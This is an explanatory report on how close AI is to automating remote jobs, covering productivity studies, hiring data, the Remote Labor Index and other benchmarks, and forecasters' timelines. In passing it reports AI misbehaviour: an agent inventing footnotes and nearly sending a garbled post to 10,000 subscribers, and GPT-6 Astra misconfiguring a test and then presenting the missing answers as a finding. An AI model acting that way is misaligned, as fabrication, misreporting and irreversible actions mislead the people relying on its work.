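Ho finds writing articles easier than building the web page, yet he expected AI to take longer to learn to write them. Good writing is hard to score, so developers can't easily train for it, and writing is a smaller market than software. He counts about 1.7 million US software jobs with median pay of $133,000, against roughly 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. By these figures, the total software payroll is about nine times as large.

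The third task, publishing a finished article on two websites, takes a person about two hours. This was the task in which an agent invented footnotes. The agent's cursor also hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than 10,000 subscribers. The agent did not send it, but a mistake like that could not have been undone. Ho estimated a 10% chance that AI could do the task by the end of 2026, the same as for the web page.

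If the three forecasts were independent, the chance of AI doing all three tasks by the end of 2026 would be 10% × 5% × 10%, or one in 2,000. A model good enough to write the article would probably be better at the other two tasks, so the combined chance is higher, though it can't exceed 5%, the lowest of the three forecasts.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all of these tasks, because he didn't pick the hardest parts of his work and would spend the time he saved on something else. His example is the Epoch podcast, which the staff prepare for by writing questions. If Claude wrote better questions than they do, the difficult part would be asking a good follow-up during the conversation. He thinks such bottlenecks can shift "surprisingly far", partly because people often discover one only after removing the previous one.

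He expects to become more of a manager between 2027 and 2029, directing several AIs and dealing with their odd failures, and to lose the job after "a handful more years". That would be somewhat after the median date for his hardest task, perhaps in the early 2030s. This is one person's judgement of how replaceable he is, after less than an hour of effort per task, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. But his test includes unclear instructions, his own taste and the websites he uses, which are hard to include in a benchmark.

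### Sudden or gradual adoption

Ho describes a job that changes bit by bit. Aschenbrenner expected the economic effect to be much more abrupt, and compared it to a sonic boom. He reasoned that companies have to do a lot of tedious work to make use of AI systems that come before drop-in workers, such as changing their procedures, connecting databases and building software around each system. A drop-in worker would need very little of this because it would fit into an existing job. Companies might therefore still be struggling to use the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and much of the gain would come at once.

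Suppose a firm could connect today's AI to its bookkeeping for $500,000 and save $100,000 a year, recovering the money in five years. If its managers expect that in two years a drop-in AI bookkeeper will cost $10,000 to set up, they should wait. If thousands of firms made the same calculation, national statistics would show little change until the year they all switched.

The shift to remote work during the pandemic may have already helped prepare firms for automation. Forked Lightning compares the digital records that remote work created to shipping containers, whose standard size later let machines handle all kinds of cargo. It cites research by Gregor Schubert, who found that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to reorganize to use AI.

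A weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is the "drop-in" worker, an AI that would have to do nearly everything in a job, including noticing what needs doing and learning from corrections. If AI gains those abilities one at a time, firms will probably use each one as it appears, and by the time the complete worker exists, the jobs it was meant to fill may look quite different. Even if the AI is easy to install, it may be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes, and a cautious firm might run it alongside its staff for a year before trusting it.

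The opposing view is that firms gain mainly by redesigning work around what AI can already do. Its supporters point out that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where companies also changed their procedures, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a company with strong incentives to get quick results.

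### Twice as many changes to the code

The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured this by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. Developers had AI coding tools with no spending limit, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound on what an ordinary firm could expect.

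A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice that original level after nine.

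These gains can't all be credited to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and how much. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers within the same calendar month, is 1.46 times. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

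By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. AI was doing most of the coding, the task most people associate with programmers. Yet total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer about twofold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting them. Some of the additional people were probably managers, who had returned to coding and whose output rose the most.

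The difficulty moved to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the team accepts it. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, problems that might take years to appear. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. This may be because older codebases contain many decisions that nobody wrote down, but the newer ones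 also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage from writing code to shipping software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the effect of using all the tools together, from code completion to agents that work alone on an assigned task.

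| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function like Barnett's, applied to each stage of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. Suppose the number of reviewed changes depends equally on code and on reviewers' time. If reviewers' time stays fixed, unlimited code raises the number of reviewed changes by only 26%. If releases depend in the same way on reviewed changes and on the time people spend preparing releases, the number of releases rises by 10%.

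Barnett's critics worried that physical work such as plumbing and nursing would hold back an economy with abundant remote work. In software development, nearly everything can be done remotely, so the bottleneck is the remote work that AI doesn't yet do, such as reviewing and releasing code. An AI that met the milestone would do this work too. Until then, automating a large share of remote tasks may raise output much less than one would expect from that share.

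Users may be a bottleneck too. More new apps have appeared on Apple's and Google's app stores, as have more new Chrome extensions, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where they might save the most.

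The two studies are consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that weaker systems would take a lot of work to integrate, but they count against the idea that companies are doing nothing until better systems arrive. The software company rebuilt its review process within months around tools that still needed people.

### Companies that replaced support staff

Customer service is a more direct test because companies have tried to replace people there. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting remote support staff again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

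In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August.

In both cases the AI could evidently handle many of the calls or chats. The companies misjudged the rest, which were presumably harder. Two well-publicised cases can't show how often replacement fails, since a firm that is happy with having replaced its support staff has little reason to announce it. Both cases also involved older and weaker AI than companies can buy now.

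Companies' statements about layoffs are not much better evidence. Forked Lightning reports that 40% of layoff announcements in May 2026 mentioned AI. Some of those firms had surely automated the work, but an executive who cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to cite AI.

### Is AI or remote work shrinking entry-level hiring?

If AI were replacing whole workers in large numbers, employment statistics should eventually show it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and find no sign of widespread job losses. But they find that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

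The 19% gap compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses payroll data from the same company, reports that since late 2022, employment of the youngest workers has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations.

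Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of the evidence against AI may instead be evidence against remote work, because the same occupations are exposed to both. The ranking of occupations by how much AI could affect them is similar to the ranking by how often employers offer remote work, with a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

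Researchers studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025 to explain why the share of new hires who are junior has fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that this share is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

Tested separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work predict the fall in junior hiring about equally well. Lambert and Schindler then test them together, which is possible because the two measures don't rank occupations identically. According to Forked Lightning, lawyers are relatively more exposed to remote work and receptionists to AI, and junior hiring has fallen further in occupations like law. When occupations are compared within states or regions, a one-step increase in exposure to remote work was associated with a 1.69-point fall in the junior share when tested alone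 and a 1.42-point fall when tested alongside AI. The figure for AI dropped from 1.34 to 0.41 points.

The timing supports the researchers' case. The junior share of new hires began falling in early 2022 and was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with similar firms that hadn't, and found that the junior share later fell further at the firms that had.

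Their explanation is that a junior employee is partly an investment. In their model, the value of a junior to the firm is

V = (o − s − w + λS) / (r + λ + δ)

where o is what the junior produces in a year, s is the value of the senior staff's time spent on supervision, and w is the wage. S is the value to the firm of a senior employee, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

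A firm loses $5,000 a year on a junior who produces $50,000, needs $10,000 of supervision and earns $45,000. But hiring her is worth about $31,000 to the firm if a senior is worth $60,000 in total, juniors take an average of three years to become senior, 10% of juniors leave each year and the interest rate is 5%. If remote work raises supervision costs to $15,000 a year and lengthens training to four years, the value of hiring her drops to $12,500.

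AI could have a similar effect. If it does the routine part of her work more cheaply, so that her contribution falls to $45,000, she is worth about $21,000. The two causes are hard to separate because both make juniors less attractive and leave experienced staff largely unaffected. AI could also shrink entry-level hiring without being able to do a junior's whole job, if it does enough of the routine work that the training no longer pays for itself.

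The Stanford researchers say their pattern holds when they control for remote work and when they exclude technology companies. The two sides may disagree partly because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count how many young people in the US have jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires in four countries. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025. The Stanford gap has kept widening since August 2025, while remote work in the US has been flat or slightly falling. Remote work could still be having a delayed effect, but a gap that grows while AI agents spread fits the AI explanation somewhat better.

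Studies of what firms actually did with AI are divided too. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, as summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but it was no larger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI.

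Forked Lightning argues that remote work and AI have both been causes, one after the other. Remote work made juniors harder to train and turned their routine tasks into digital records, and then AI began doing those tasks. Only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, so it can hardly have caused a fall that began two years earlier. This two-stage account seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. Lambert and Schindler themselves say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

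Stanford researchers divided occupations by how people use Claude, distinguishing between handing over a whole task and working on it with the AI. Employment of the youngest workers fell, or grew less, in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but it had no clear relationship with how much people work with the AI.

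## How close AI agents are to doing paid remote projects

By July 2026, the best AI agent could complete about one in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough for a client to accept the work. When the Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed one in forty. The Index is probably the most direct test so far of AI on paid remote work, because it uses whole projects that freelancers were paid to do, and people judge the results.

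### What the Index contains

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) with the data company Scale AI. The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, which gave them 550 projects. They removed projects that were incomplete or that evaluators couldn't judge fairly, and ended up with 240, including a few dozen from people whose work they had found elsewhere online.

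Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60, or about $22 an hour. The freelancers reported their own hours, but these match their pay fairly well.

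The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring or customer service. They left out back-end programming because evaluators view all the work on a web page and would have little to look at.

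Mazeika and colleagues call the remaining projects highly representative of remote knowledge work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) disagree somewhat. They point out that the Index tilts towards multimedia because the result must be something people can see or hear, so it is better evidence about video editors and designers than about accountants.

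### How people grade the work

An evaluator reads the brief, compares the AI's files with the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The AI passes if its deliverable is at least as good as the professional's, and its automation rate is the share of projects it passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but an AI could satisfy every item and still produce a design that no client would pay for.

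In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, three people judge each project and the majority decides. The *RLI* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because nearly every deliverable failed when agreement was measured. Two evaluators who ignored the work and each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

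So few AI deliverables passed that the automation rate could hardly distinguish one early agent from another. Evaluators therefore also compared pairs of AI deliverables and used the results to give each agent an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, with the professionals fixed at 1,000. Newer models earned steadily higher ratings even while their automation rates barely moved.

Most of the early failures were basic. According to Scale AI, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, such as childish drawings, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos cut short. Some had corrupt files, and some showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound effects and other audio work, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

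### From 6 projects to 38

The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes the small differences easier to judge.

| Agent | Setup | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | Its own product | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved in-house scaffold | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI with a critic | 6.25% | 15 |
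| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code with a critic | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code with a critic | 15.8% | 38 |

The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% was four more projects, which could easily be luck, but the rise to 38 projects is too large to explain that way. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate would be between about 12% and 21%.

Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* also gives 16.1%, and dates the restriction to 12 June and the model's return to 1 July. A score of 16.1% corresponds to passing 35 of 218 projects, and the later score of 15.8% to passing 38 of 240, so the model presumably passed three of the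 remaining 22. The later score is the better one to use because it covers all 240 projects.

Neither organisation seems to have published a score for any newer model by late November 2026, though several stronger ones have come out. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still described the scores as low single digits that month, a description that was four months out of date. Epoch AI's quality grade for the benchmark was "Not enough info".

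### Models, scaffolds and budgets

Fable 5 also had a much better setup than the agents of October 2025. Brand and Burnham learned that the first agents in the in-house scaffolds had one hour per project and little useful software. These agents worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run. An agent that worked through the command line relied on a separate video generator, Google's Veo, which had trouble drawing legible text. Each project had a budget of $30.

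Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new arrangement in which Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's run in Codex CLI. Developers already use both programs, but here they have an added tool for clicking and typing in graphical applications. The agents get more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a powerful graphics chip when they need one. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

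The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots, checks everything against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back for revision until it approves the result or the money runs out. The center says this improves results but hasn't published scores with and without the critic.

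Nobody has published a score for Fable 5 in the old setup or for Opus 4.6 in the new one, so the gain can only be divided roughly between the model and the setup. The automation rate doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, when both the model and the setup changed. It nearly doubled again from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, with the same scaffold. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per token, and the Center for AI Safety set the higher limit so that most projects could finish. The second increase therefore probably came mostly from the model.

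Better scaffolds alone hadn't helped weaker models much. The researchers told Brand and Burnham that they had added software and extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still passed only nine projects.

The setup hardly matters for judging what AI can do, since a firm could use Claude Code too, but it does matter for extrapolating from the scores. If the original setup hid half of what the agents of 2025 could do, the best of them should have scored 5%, and the improvement since then was about threefold instead of sixfold. Some gains from a better setup also can't be repeated, because a developer can fix a problem like a one-hour time limit only once.

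If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 ($150 divided by its acceptance rate of 0.158), compared with the professionals' average of $633. The AI's actual spending is lower because most projects finish under the limit, but the estimate leaves out the cost of having someone find the one good deliverable among five or six bad ones. Mazeika and colleagues measure "autoflation", the percentage a client would save across all the projects by always using the cheapest successful worker, human or AI. This measure excludes the cost of failed attempts, so it is most useful to a client who knows in advance which projects the AI can do.

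Even the best agent's work usually fell short. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables, including the ring and the advertisement, and says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished. In the third project, an architectural one, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured.

### An AI judge that was too generous

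Paying trained people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the work being evaluated. The researchers used work by four older agents to adjust the evaluator's strictness until it passed about 3% of their projects, as the human evaluators had. Then they tested it on work by two models they hadn't used for the adjustment.

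| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold, which would have put it above the 15.8% that people later gave Fable 5. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores could help a developer see which of two versions is better, but they don't show how close either is to professional quality.

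The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails for the same reason the agents do, which is that AI is still weak at using computer programs. To catch the fake bathroom, the judge has to open the 3D project in the right program and inspect it. Alternatively, newer models may produce work that looks better at a glance, which would make a strictness setting tuned on clumsier work too lenient. In either case, AI-graded scores are likely to overstate agents' abilities more as models improve.

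### Long projects were no harder than short ones

METR's 50% time horizon, which Ho used in his forecast, works as a measure only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Index's projects by how long the professional had taken, the models' success rates were flat or rose slightly with length.

The Index can therefore be used to test whether task length predicts success. The professionals' hours are close to log-normal, with a median of 11.5 and a mean of 28.9, which implies that about 60% of the projects took less than 16 hours. If success depended only on length, a model with Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours should complete somewhat over half of the projects. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June as a version of Mythos with safeguards, completed 15.8%.

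This doesn't refute METR's figures, because METR measures horizons on software tasks and the Index consists mostly of other kinds of work. But it does mean that forecasters can't assume AI will do remote projects once the horizon passes the length of a typical one. Shortening the horizon to allow for harder work wouldn't help either. If a model passes 16% of projects at every length, there is no length at which it passes half, so there is no horizon to extrapolate.

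In the last section's example of a month-end close, an AI was less likely to get through a long chain of steps than a short one. The Index doesn't contradict this, because the hours a person needs are a poor measure of the number of steps. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and thought the long ones mostly involve a lot of fiddly detail that takes people time. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a model and five animations for a pair of earbuds, but software can do some kinds of detailed work quickly. The Center for AI Safety says current AI models finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a professional does quickly.

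The flat line comes from only a few dozen successes spread over many lengths, so noise could be obscuring a modest slope, and the Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve. On OSWorld 2.0, which consists entirely of desktop office work, longer tasks were harder. Length may predict difficulty well within one kind of work but poorly across many kinds. The 99% question covers all of them, so its date could depend on a few difficult skills, such as transcribing music, even if the jobs that need them are short.

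### Three other tests of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks, each taking a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Most tasks involve research and writing, and the output is usually an Office file. Experts compare the model's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%.

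Newer GDPval results are hard to compare with that one. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares models with each other, not with people. Claude Opus 5 rated 1,861 on its second edition, according to the newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, but no rating on this scale marks professional-level work. OpenAI has also made an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model gained 6.2 percentage points on it, but does not give the starting score.

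APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take an expert about two hours. One example is working out whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The files an agent needs are mixed in with duplicates, abandoned drafts and papers about other clients. About 90% of the answers are text, and an AI checks each answer against a list of facts.

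The best APEX-Agents score was 30% in February. In the summer, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* put Claude Opus 5 first with 43.5%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed the same model at 65.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Claude Opus 5's two scores probably come from different versions of the test, because a released model would not gain 22 points on the same test and Mercor has since published version 1.1. So part of the rise from 30% to 75.5% probably comes from the change of test. On another Mercor test, which is closer to the accountant's work and uses accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 61.8%.

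Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by researchers at UC Berkeley, takes its fields from the US government's list of occupations, excluding physical industries. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, its 122 public tasks include laying out a circuit board, calculating legal fees from a billing register and diagnosing a failing payment system. A fixed program checks each result against a hidden correct answer. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of tasks fully completed, and it scored 77.4% with partial credit. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score is 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 73.1%, which may put it slightly ahead of Carbon on that measure.

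| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Real freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Written by experts in 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Written by experts in banking, consulting and law | Professional workflows in 55 sub-industries |
| Who or what grades | People, against the professional's deliverable | Experts, against a professional's version | An AI, against a list of facts | A fixed program, against a hidden answer |
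| Best score | 15.8% (July 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

The grading method limits which tasks a test can include. When a fixed program does the grading, an attractive appearance can't raise the score, but each task must have a checkable answer, which excludes much of what designers and writers do. Human graders can judge almost any kind of work, but they are slow.

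The research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from the O\*NET list, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few valuable fields (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The best score at its launch in November was 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). This choice of fields is sensible for tracking the strongest models, but it doesn't help answer the 99% question, which covers remote jobs in every field.

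### Why GDPval and the Index disagreed in 2025

In 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was approaching professionals' quality on many office tasks, but the best agent failed 97.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The gap was just as wide in February 2026, when the success rates were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Index. Both tests use human graders and count a tie as a success, so most of the gap must come from other differences between them.

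To explain the gap between GDPval and Index scores, Brand and Burnham point to the Index's longer projects and to AI's general weakness at images, sound and video. The first reason looks doubtful, because long projects on the Index later turned out to be no harder than short ones. The second fits better, because GDPval mostly asks for text and Office files, which language models are good at. Even on the Index, the early successes included written reports and data retrieval, the projects most like GDPval's. The first Index scores were also somewhat too low because of the one-hour limit and missing software, though later tests of Opus 4.5 suggest that this explains only a little of the gap.

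The tests also grade work differently. A GDPval expert picks the better of two documents, while an Index evaluator decides whether a client would accept the work as what they ordered, and one missing file can be enough to fail it. Brand and Burnham note that outsiders don't know how much graders on either test judge the work as a paying customer would and how much they respond to surface polish.

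Mazeika and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that GDPval shows AI's large potential to assist people with common tasks, while the Index shows how rarely it can take over a project. This is partly right, but a GDPval task is also a complete piece of work with a deliverable. The two tests probably differ more in the kind of output they require than in whether they measure assistance or automation. Accountants would have been wrong to feel safe because of the 2.5% result in 2025, since hardly any of the failures were in work like theirs.

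### Why high scores wouldn't show full automation

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on the Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents wouldn't mean that AI had automated the professions these benchmarks draw on. An agent gets one fixed set of instructions and hands in one set of files. Nobody answers its questions, changes the assignment halfway through or sends back a draft with comments. GDPval and the Index also supply exactly the information the task needs, whereas an employee has to find it among everything else on the company's drives. APEX-Agents does make the agent search through unrelated files, but the agent still doesn't have to know the firm's policies or the boss's current concerns.

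They expect people in these professions to spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already did with coding agents in early 2026. The benchmarks would then measure how useful AI is as an assistant, and would resemble SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that covers a small part of programmers' work.

The argument is strongest for GDPval, which uses single tasks taken from salaried jobs. It is weaker for the Index because, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, freelancers often get little more than a brief and some files. A perfect score on the Index would mean that AI could do nearly everything some freelancers sell. But Mazeika and colleagues had to remove projects that needed human interaction, and a freelance animator may spend a good part of the week finding out what clients want.

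Epoch AI has since tested six models on 11 tasks closer to its own staff's work, grading them by the standards for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the required items on average. An employee's work has to meet all of them, so every one of these tasks would have gone back for revision.

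The models often failed because of poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many of Epoch's charts to learn from. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. Epoch also tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

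Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 can usually do it in one try, which makes these scores lower than they might be. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test useful for comparing models, but the score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

### What a test of a whole remote job would need

A better test could start from Ng's proposal, in which a judge secretly plans several days of work. To cover the accountant's job, the test would have to run longer, say for two month-ends, partly to check whether a correction made in the first month still holds in the second. The AI would get her accounts and the firm's real files. Clients and colleagues would answer its messages, sometimes late or wrongly, and it would have to notice some tasks without being told. Someone would record every hour the staff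 spent supervising it.

A newly hired person should do the same job as the AI for comparison, since new employees also make mistakes and the AI only needs to match people. Human graders would not know who did which work, and would count serious errors, such as a payment sent to the wrong supplier, more heavily than minor ones. The jobs should be a random sample of the remote jobs in a fixed year, in proportion to how many people hold them. This sample would include customer service, tutoring, insurance and other work that existing tests leave out because it is hard to grade or not exciting enough.

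The sample would have to be large. An AI that could do exactly 99% of remote jobs would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen ones without a failure (0.99^300), so if an AI passes all 300, one can be fairly confident that it can do at least 99%. Hiring a person to work for a month in each job for comparison would take 25 years of work and cost about $1.9 million at $40 an hour, before paying any judges. An AI company could afford that. But an AI that could do 99.5% of the jobs would still fail at least one of the 300 more than 75% of the time, so a fair test would need a larger sample and would have to allow some failures. For Alexander's 90% threshold, 29 jobs without a failure would be enough.

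## When forecasters expect the milestone and why they disagree

*AI Timelines* gives three median forecasts, made in November 2023, for when AI could replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063). Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Cotra gave a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's median scenario or a faster one, and 15% to Erdil's or a slower one.

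### How the dates have moved

Erdil has changed his forecast the most. In early 2025, in a comment under the dialogue, he shortened his estimate for the automation of all remote jobs to 30 years, or about 2055, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. In April 2025 he gave a median of about 20 years, or 2045.

Cotra wrote in early 2025 that her timelines had become "substantially shorter" and now resembled those of Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had put his own estimate at the geometric mean of her 2023 estimate of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4, which is about 7 years. That suggests a date around 2031, though Cotra didn't name a year. In late 2023 she had funded tests of AI agents that she expected to stay useful for two to three years. By early 2025, agents looked likely to reach top scores on them in half that time.

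Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that her newer forecasts for software engineering, made in January 2026, already looked "much too conservative" the following month.

In early 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. His later published dates are mostly for the automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's human software engineers. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, said in January that his team had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. According to the AI Futures Project, his own median was late 2029 at that time and mid-2028 by April. An AI that could do 99% of remote jobs could probably do the programmers' jobs too, so his median for the remote-work milestone should now be 2028 or later.

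The August update from the AI Futures Project brought the dates slightly closer again. In one of its methods, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies work twice as fast, and that this speed-up will reach about 20 times when the automated coder arrives. He assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

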